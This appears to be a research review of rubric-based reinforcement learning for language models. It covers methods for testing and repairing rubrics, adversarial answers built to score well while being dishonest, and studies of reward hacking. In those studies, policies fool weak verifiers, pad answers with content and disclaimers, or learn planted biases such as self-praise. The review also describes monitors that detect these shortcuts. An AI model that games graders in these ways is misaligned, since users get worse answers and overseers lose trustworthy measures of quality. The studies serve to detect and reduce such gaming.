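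A stronger model also struggled to diagnose rubrics by reading them. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight known ways, such as by merging criteria or making them easy to game. Claude Opus 4.8 read the damaged and intact versions and diagnosed them correctly 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound.

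The text does contain more information than that, since a simple classifier identified the type of damage 75.0% of the time from 17 measurements, such as how many criteria a simulated panel of experts considered essential. However, the classifier relied on how these measurements changed from the intact rubric to the damaged one, and a developer with a new rubric has no intact version. The panel's votes also implied that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. GPT-5.5 simulated all five panellists, though, so the human experts may have been right.

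Other text measures are cruder. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes a rubric as verifiable if it contains a numerical threshold, so a rubric with the wrong threshold would also count. By this measure, 96.4% of GPT-5's rubrics were verifiable.

### Testing a criterion with two pairs of answers

The method in *Rubrics on Trial* starts with an empty rubric and mostly adds one criterion at a time, though it can also split a criterion into parts. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the criteria, wrote the test answers and compared them. Each proposed criterion goes through these steps:

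1. Write an answer that meets the new criterion and all the existing ones.
2. Edit it as little as possible so that it fails the new criterion but still meets the others.
3. From scratch, write the best possible answer that fails the new criterion and meets the others.
4. Edit that answer as little as possible so that it meets the new criterion too.
5. Compare the two answers in each pair by how well they fulfil the user's request, without looking at the rubric. Keep the criterion only if the compliant answer wins both times.

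The first pair would let too many criteria through, because removing what a criterion demands often removes something useful as well. Suppose a user asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime. The rubric already requires the answer 29, and the proposer suggests also requiring at least two separate reasoning steps to check the options. The first compliant answer factorises 21, 27 and 33, then notes that 29 has no divisors except 1 and itself. Editing it to fail the criterion leaves only the letter of the right option. The compliant answer wins because it gives a reason, not because it has two steps.

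In the second pair, the best answer without two steps points out that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this argument into two steps makes it no better. The two answers tie, so the method rejects the two-step criterion as unnecessary. It would keep the criterion requiring 29, since any answer that fails it is wrong.

The second comparison can therefore detect one kind of artifact, an exemplar's arbitrary choice among equally good options. For example, one of the rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues made "about 150 mEq" of sodium bicarbonate an essential criterion. To test it, a model would write the best answer it could with a different dose. If that answer were just as safe, changing the dose to 150 mEq would not improve it, and the criterion would be removed. But if the model can't write a good alternative, the exemplar's choice will look necessary even when it is arbitrary.

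### The training run that the theorem imagines

Yang and colleagues justify judging rubrics by answers with a theorem about an idealised training run. It assumes that the trained policy meets every criterion every time and otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting policy. For any policy q that always meets the rubric,

KL(q ‖ starting policy) = KL(q ‖ compliant part) − log(share of starting answers that comply)

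The compliant part is the starting policy restricted to answers that meet the rubric. The last term does not depend on q, so the divergence is smallest when q equals the compliant part. In this ideal case, training only filters out answers that fail the rubric. A developer could then rank two rubrics without training by taking the starting policy's answers that meet each rubric and comparing their average quality.

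For a new criterion, the predicted gain in quality is

(1 − p) × (average quality with the criterion met − average quality with it failed)

Both averages cover only answers that meet the existing rubric, and p is the share of those that already meet the new criterion. If p is 0.9 and the difference in quality is 0.1, adding the criterion gains only 0.01.

In practice, policies rarely meet every criterion and verifiers make mistakes. A second theorem allows for incomplete compliance under extra conditions, but still assumes the verifier's verdicts are correct. The practical test also departs from the theory by replacing the averages with a single pair of answers, which a model other than the policy may write. The theorem does not cover the second pair, because the best answer that fails a criterion is not typical.

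### Better rankings, smaller gains in training

Yang and colleagues used the finished rubrics to choose between answers in nine test sets from JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers, and ties again counted as half right. (Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors when they tested rubrics on strong answers, so their figures are not comparable.)

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
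|---|---|
| Direct generation from the prompt | 71.07% |
| Step by step, comparing rubric texts | 74.28% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 76.01% |
| Step by step, first pair of answers only | 76.11% |
| Step by step, second pair only | 77.25% |
| Step by step, both pairs | 79.24% |

The advantage was smaller after training. The researchers used each kind of rubric to train three small Qwen policies on about 2,000 everyday prompts, then evaluated each policy on five measures. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases, but they led Zhang and colleagues' method by an average of only 0.9 points (range −0.2 to 2.8). On the hard portion of HealthBench, which tests health, a subject the training prompts did not target, the lead was 0.2 to 0.6 points.

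The lead was larger on win rates corrected for length or formatting, averaging 1.4 points compared with 0.8 on raw win rates. This is what one would expect if the second pair removes criteria that merely encourage longer or more elaborate answers.

Yang and colleagues also tested sensitivity to style. They took pairs from RM-Bench, kept the better answer concise, and presented the worse answer in three versions: concise, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Accuracy generally fell when the worse answer was longer or formatted, most sharply for chat and safety questions. Rubrics that had passed both comparisons did better against the long versions than directly generated rubrics in all four subject areas. They also did better than rubrics tested with only the first pair, which came from the same proposer with the same instructions, so testing with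 the second pair probably caused that improvement.

Even the best rubrics lost accuracy, so some preference for style remained. That preference could come from the criteria or from the verifier, which was the same throughout. The test also left out Zhang and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show whether comparing strong exemplars makes a rubric more or less sensitive to style.

### Do improvements carry over to an expert's rubric?

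If experts have already written a rubric for a prompt, a developer can compare a generated rubric with theirs. One common check, which *Rubricon* uses, is whether the two rubrics rank the same answers similarly. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-5.6 Terra edit each of its answers to 105 HealthBench prompts to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. They then graded the edited answers with the physicians' rubric.

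Editing answers to meet the generated criteria barely improved them on the physicians' criteria. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics, the edited answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had missed. When Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them, the edited answers showed no significant gain. Editing answers to fail the generated criteria had a much larger effect, and the edited answers failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. The generated rubrics were therefore better at detecting a decline in quality than at showing how to improve a good answer.

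Editing answers to meet one criterion at a time gave a similar result. Of the generated criteria that an answer initially failed, 82% to 87% could be met without gaining any points from the physicians. Failed criteria matter for training because a policy has nothing to learn from a criterion it always meets. More conventional measures did not reveal the problem. All three rubric writers got mediocre scores on them, and one measure of overlap in meaning fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 when the researchers used a stricter definition of a match.

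Generated rubrics may still be useful for training despite these results. Rubrics written from the prompt alone greatly improved Zhang and colleagues' policy on the same benchmark, though that policy was much weaker than GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra already gets most of the basics right, so the criteria it fails are more likely to be optional or eccentric. A physicians' rubric can also leave out things that would improve an answer. Exemplars are supposed to help most with answers that are already good, but Skalnes and colleagues tested only rubrics written without them.

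### Answers written to cheat

Another way to test a rubric is to look for bad answers that score well. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), GPT-4o wrote answers that met a rubric but were poor in ways the rubric did not cover. GPT-4o then rated their overall quality, and a higher rating meant the rubric had fewer gaps to exploit.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, applied this idea to misplaced confidence. Each of their 169 tasks supplies a small set of documents and presses for a conclusion that the documents cannot support, so an honest answer has to say what is missing. A *certificate* for each task lists what an honest answer must include and what it must not claim. The test has four steps:

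1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, with no hint that anything is wrong.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer that aims for the highest score, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the first answer against the certificate.

The attack succeeds if the answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

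In one task, the user demands a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave 20 of its 100 points for answering 0.0% because no prevention trials existed, which mistakes a lack of evidence for evidence of no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

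In Qin and colleagues' main comparison, which used 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% of Opus 5's rubrics and 26% of GPT-5.4-mini's, with nine other models in between. For the three Claude models with results broken down by task type, most successful attacks were on tasks with too little evidence, where 52% to 60% of attacks succeeded, and none were on tasks with a false premise.

On 45 hard tasks, which the researchers chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. A crude rubric that asked only for a decisive, well-cited answer failed on 64% of these tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that a specific criterion gives an attacker a target, such as a number to state. Refining a rubric with exemplars also makes its criteria more specific, which helps only if the specifics are correct.

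Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on the hard tasks. This shows that a rubric can reward honesty on those tasks, but the comparison is partly circular because the final check uses the same certificates. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered Opus 5's failure rate from 36% to 22% and Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%.

### Repairing a rubric after an attack

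Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use such attacks to improve the rubric. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats a cycle of attack and repair:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task in some serious way, and names the defect.
2. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, confirms that the defect is real and serious.
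4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, and the repaired one also checks the location. In another, a rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't include the correct one, so a wrong definition passes. The repaired criterion includes the correct definition.

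With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writing the rubrics, RubricArmor averaged 77.09% on the nine test sets, against 73.97% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 70.11% for direct generation. The average rubric on JudgeBench grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the improvement did not come from much longer rubrics. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.69%, which is further evidence that criticising a rubric's text is not enough.

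These averages can't be compared with those in *Rubrics on Trial*, which used a different model to write the rubrics. Matching the models wouldn't be enough, because with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as rubric writer and GPT-4.1-mini as verifier, direct generation scored 67% on JudgeBench in one paper and 83% in the other. Different prompts or settings could explain the gap, which is larger than the average improvement from either method.

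In training, RubricArmor also came first in 13 of 15 cases, again with an average lead of about 1 point over Zhang and colleagues' method. It led on all six win rates that corrected for length or formatting. The two papers used the same benchmarks, judge model and three untrained policies, yet their scores for those policies differ by 0.6 points on average and by up to 1.7. Both methods probably help a little, but many of the individual leads are too small to be strong evidence.

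### Where tests with answers fall short

All these methods rely on a model to judge the answers, and the choice of model can change the result. Qin and colleagues kept 45 of Opus 5's rubrics, the attacks and the scores fixed, and changed only the model that checked answers against the certificates. The share of attacks judged successful was 33.3% with Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

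A weak model's verdicts may hardly depend on the answers it grades. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded 493 pairs of answers that should have received opposite verdicts on the same criterion. It reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs, though some of the answers or criteria may have been faulty.

A judge's preferences can also keep an artifact in the rubric. If the comparator in *Rubrics on Trial* favors medical disclaimers, an answer with a disclaimer could win both comparisons, and the criterion that rewards disclaimers would stay. *Rubrics on Trial* instructs the comparator not to credit extra length or formatting for its own sake, but instructions can't cover every habit. The risk is greater because the same model also proposes the criteria and writes the answers.

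A rubric can instead be tested against human judgements. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a system that trains a model to rewrite search queries. The system uses a rubric for training only after the rubric has ranked rewrites in the order human experts prefer, including on held-out examples. Testing one rubric for a whole task takes a fixed amount of expert time, but testing separate rubrics for thousands of prompts would take far more.

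A long training run tests a rubric harder than any of these tests do. *Rubrics on Trial* uses four answers to judge a criterion, whereas a training run grades many thousands, and policies do exploit rubrics during training. A policy can also exploit the verifier's mistakes, and a better rubric may not prevent that.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics under milder pressure, without an attacker. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and a rubric written by Claude Opus selected the best. The rubric selected an honest answer on all 13 tasks that had at least one, while the other 5 tasks had none. The result is encouraging, but five answers per task is a very small sample, and the researchers did not test larger samples or training.

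A rubric's value also depends on when the policy trains on it. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the rubric as the policy's errors change. Retraining from the start with only the final rubric recovered 5.0% of the method's gain on the hard portion of HealthBench and 20.7% on a dental benchmark. Criteria that suit a policy late in training may help it little at the start, so a single test before training could misjudge them.

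## How does over-optimisation of a rubric show itself?

Over-optimisation shows itself when the verifier's score keeps rising while a stronger judge's score falls. This happened after about step 240 in a medical training run by Yang and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' long runs, refined rubrics only delayed the decline.

The verifier's score can rise without better answers in two ways. The verifier may pass criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be worse because the rubric leaves out something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately. Three of its six authors also worked on *Chasing the Tail*.

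### Fooling the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers on the same rubrics, but these grades did not affect training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

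A policy that is improving and a policy that is fooling its verifier both gain credit for new criteria. The *exploitation rate* is the share of that new credit which the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A criterion is newly credited if the verifier passes it at the current checkpoint but failed it at the previous one. In an invented example, the policy answers the question about warfarin and ibuprofen at steps 100 and 125.

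| Criterion (weight) | Verifier, step 100 | Verifier, step 125 | Panel judges who accept it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding (3) | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller (2) | No | Yes | 3 |
| Lists urgent signs of bleeding (1) | No | Yes | 0 |
| Advises calling the prescribing doctor (1) | No | Yes | 1 |

The last three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 4. The panel unanimously rejects one of them, which has a weight of 1, so the exploitation rate is 25%. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 50%, so requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative.

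With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Making the policy larger did not help. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in medicine, the rate rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

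A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy is exploiting the verifier more often. Suppose the verifier wrongly credits 6 new criteria between every two checkpoints, while the number of genuine gains falls from 10 to 3 as the policy has less left to learn. The rate then rises from 38% to 67% even though the number of new errors is the same. The scores are stronger evidence. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so wrong credits must have been accumulating.

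HealthBench scores followed the same pattern as the panel's. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. This over-optimised policy still scored higher than the untrained model, but it had lost about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of medical answers that experts had graded, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and failures equal importance. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. Since GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credits in GPT-OSS-120B's runs. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so they could not measure how much the results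 vary between runs, although the contrast between the two verifiers appeared in both subjects.

### Three kinds of verifier error

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted them into three kinds of error. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the verifier wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the criterion is enough | 36.0% | Names a safer painkiller and its maximum dose | The painkiller without the dose |
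| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | Tells the user not to take ibuprofen before asking a doctor | A remark that the combination is risky |
| Something related counts as the same | 29.4% | Says that the combination can cause stomach bleeding | A remark that ibuprofen can upset the stomach |

The verifier was instructed to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, yet its most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was to pass a criterion that was only partly met. Zhang and colleagues' rule that each criterion should test only one thing would give the verifier fewer chances to make this error.

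GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. These proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of grading by rubric rather than one model's blind spots. Their sorting method may exaggerate the similarity, though. GPT-5.4 described each case in one sentence that left out the subject matter, and a smaller model classified those sentences, so rather different mistakes could look alike.

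### How soon does a policy find a bias?

In ordinary training, a verifier has many overlapping biases and nobody knows when the policy began to exploit any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

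where the bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The feature was one of four: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench. They dated the discovery of a bias to the first step at which two things were true: the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward, and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

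| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Blessing | – | Never |
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health | Format | – | Never |

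The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before the policy had found any of the biases. It compares the odds that a good answer has the feature with the odds that a poor one does, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. The policy generally found such features sooner, probably because rewarding good answers also spreads the features they often contain, like the headings in the thrombosis example, before the bonus has had much effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never found two of the biases because the features were too rare in those kinds of answer.

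Of the three planted biases, the policy found self-praise last, but that bias lowered the HealthBench score the most. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The model scored 44.4 after training with a bias towards certain words, 43.2 with a bias towards blessings, and 36.1 with a bias towards self-praise.

Six successful runs with one small model are weak evidence for a general rule about timing. The ordinary rubric score also came from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, so the "clean" part of the reward still contains that model's biases.

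### Warning signs that need no panel

A panel of three leading models is expensive to consult at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper sign, the *self-internalization gap*, which they compute from the policy's own probabilities:

1. Add the rubric to the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Compute the average log probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view.
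3. Compute it again for the same answer with only the user's prompt in view.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the answers.

If a typical token has a probability of 70% with the rubric and 60% without it, the gap is log(0.6/0.7), or about −0.15. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. This target is demanding, because in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini the panel scored the policy's answers between 0.75 and 0.83 when the policy could see the rubric, and never above 0.38 when it could not.

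The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, around the time the panel's score peaked, whereas the verifier's score peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score out of 100, compared with between 0.45 and 1.81 points for stopping at the verifier's highest score. The gap was therefore an accurate sign of over-optimisation, though ignoring it would have lost little in these runs.

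Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training log for a shortcut, without access to the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, hypothesises what has changed, counts how often that feature appears, and estimates when it began to spread. The best version's estimate was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs in which the policy found the bias. Two simpler monitors, which examined answers one step at a time, missed three of the six. A blessing at the end of one answer looks harmless, and only comparing answers over time shows that the policy has learned to add one everywhere.

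### Exploiting the rubric itself

A better verifier does not help when the answer really does meet the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final medical policy from the GPT-OSS-120B run, which had few verifier errors. The same three models from the panel judged the answers with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they rated the answers from 1 to 7 without it.

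| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The self-internalization gap kept closing until the end of the run, so it did not reveal this decline. The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but it can't show whether those criteria are wrong.

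Some of the decline reflects the judges' instructions. They were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They were also told to base the mark for factual correctness on the number of false claims, so an answer three times as long can lose marks even if each claim is just as likely to be true. That standard is defensible for medical advice, but judges with other instructions might have scored the trained policy higher.

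The effect was weaker on HealthBench prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where both kinds of judging produced a winner, and overall quality fell by 0.24 points. A stronger verifier also reduced the drop in quality. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

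### Why packing things in pays

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. *Presence-based* criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding a fault, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

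| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met by untrained model | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or manner | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
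| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimers had the largest gain, but the judges' rating for safety did not improve. The split between presence-based and absence-based criteria is debatable, since the classifier counted a request for jargon-free language as presence-based. But the presence-based group would still have almost 79% of the weight if all the style criteria were moved out of it.

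The imbalance is hard to avoid because a proposer can list the facts an answer should contain but not all the ways it might mislead or ramble. Penalties can also backfire in training, as they did with RubricHub.

An extra paragraph can earn points under such a rubric and rarely loses any. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts across checkpoints and found that answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the policy made more false claims because it made more claims overall, not because each claim became less reliable. Meeting absence-based criteria was not correlated with length.

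These correlations can't show that the imbalance caused the bloat. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the incentive more directly by editing answers to 300 medical prompts and grading them again. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, and adding relevant but unrequested material raised it by 22.7. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

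The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B three times on RubricHub's medical rubrics. Its average score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its answers became about four times as long. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether an answer suits the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", one of the trained models replied with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

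A policy trained to write answers 42% shorter scored 27.1, so length alone did not explain the fall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the fall to adding up the criteria, which lets several easy points make up for a missed decision. When the verifier read the same criteria as a whole and gave one mark, the score fell only to 36.7. The harm also depended on the task. On general criteria, such as answering the main request first, the trained policies got worse in medicine, science and dialogue but better in creative and practical writing.

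### From strong answers to bloated ones

A rubric drawn from exemplars could encourage this packing-in even if it leaves out their style. The proposer collects merits from several answers, so the rubric can require more than any one of them contains. In the thrombosis example, a policy could outscore both exemplars by including everything either mentioned, plus a disclaimer. Each exemplar also reflects choices about what to leave out, which a list of its contents does not capture. The policy may therefore develop a bloated style of its own, even if it avoids the exemplars' headings and stock phrases.

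This is an inference, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not compare the trained policies with exemplars. Exemplars can't be the only source of the imbalance, because presence-based criteria also carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics.

One result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fits the inference. The researchers also fine-tuned the same untrained model on finished answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. On the physicians' criteria, this model scored 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model and 26.0 for the rubric-trained policy. It also did slightly better on the prompt-specific criteria. The finished answers showed the model how much to say, which the summed rubric did not. However, fine-tuning on them lowered accuracy on a medical exam benchmark by 5.7 points, compared with 2.6 for rubric training. Physicians wrote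 the criteria, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers. In a separate test, it agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

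## What slows over-optimisation during training?

A policy can exploit a rubric more easily when the criteria never change. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. The summary satisfies "well-organized" whatever the answer contains, so the policy earns credit for it at every step and on every prompt with a similar criterion. To counter this, they leave out a random part of the rubric each time.

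### How Rubric Dropout works

The method changes only the reward:

1. For each prompt, choose a random share f of the criteria to leave out, but keep at least three.
2. Score every rollout for that prompt on the remaining criteria.
3. Compute advantages and update the policy as usual.
4. Make a new random choice at the next step.

Dropout needs no extra grading because the verifier already grades the whole rubric in one call. It is named after a technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

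GRPO compares a prompt's rollouts with one another, so they must all be scored on the same subset of criteria. For example, a rubric might have six equally weighted criteria, of which dropout removes three. Answer A meets criteria 1 to 4, and answer B meets 1 to 3.

| Selection | Criteria for A | Criteria for B | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
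| Shared | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Shared | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Answer A meets every criterion that answer B meets, plus one more, but separate selections of criteria would give B the higher score 13% of the time. Separate selections could also give two identical answers different rewards, and GRPO would then reinforce one of them by chance. With a shared selection, A sometimes ties with B but never scores lower.

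On average, dropout doesn't change which answers the training favours. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies an answer's expected advantage by 1 − f, a common factor that the division removes. It also adds noise with variance

f(1 − f) Σ wᵢ²δᵢ²

where δᵢ is the answer's verdict on criterion i minus the group's average verdict. Suppose one answer owes its lead to a single criterion of weight 3, and another has the same lead from three criteria of weight 1. The noise is 1.7 times as large for the first answer. Noise slows learning, so Yang and colleagues expect dropout to hold back tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it holds back general improvement. They offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

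The same calculation suggests that dropout does little to stop a policy from cramming content into its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that RubricHub's medical rubrics mostly reward including things, and a random half of such a rubric will usually have much the same imbalance.

### Why near-duplicates must go together

One RubricHub rubric is about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria cover the upper age limit. The first requires the answer to say that the condition is less common after age 5 and very rare after 7, the second requires it to explain the decline, and the third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that repeats the statement. If dropout removes one of these criteria, the other two still reward nearly the same text.

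When r criteria express one requirement and dropout removes each independently with probability f, the whole requirement disappears with probability f^r. With f = 0.5 and r = 3, that is 12.5%. *Block Dropout* removes the three together, which restores the probability to about 50%. Yang and colleagues group the criteria by similarity of meaning once, before training. They break up any group that covers more than about 40% of a rubric, since criteria on the same broad topic may still ask for different things.

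The nursemaid's elbow rubric also requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses of each of two synonyms for the condition. With dropout, the model is rewarded for such wording only some of the time, but only editing the rubric would remove the reward entirely.

### Results with two judges

Yang and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B policy on RubricHub's medical prompts and another on its science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each policy's answers. The medical policy answered the hard portion of HealthBench, and the science policy answered questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark about academic research. RubricHub's science prompts also come from ResearchQA, so the science scores cover only the 368 questions that were not used in training.

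Without dropout, the reference judge's score for the medical policy peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same policy climbed to 72. The table shows the reference judge's scores. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, peak | Late | ResearchQA, peak | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
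| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out half the criteria (50% dropout) raised the late scores by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, which the paper calculated before rounding. It also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and the reference judge rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The science score still fell steeply, dropping 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

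Late in training, answers from the policy trained without dropout consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Dropout helped most with criteria that require substance. At step 600, the science policy trained with dropout met 55.9% of the criteria that required a comparison, while the one trained without it met 41.9%. Dropout barely changed the medical policy's pass rate on communication criteria, which rose from 35.4% to 35.9%.

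Nearly all of these results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with 50% dropout, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between the repeated runs is larger than the medical gain for the 8-billion-parameter policy, but less than half the gain in science.

The evidence for Block Dropout has the same weakness. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. But the 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated runs of ordinary dropout, and the stronger one beat both Block Dropout runs.

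### What dropout adds to stopping early

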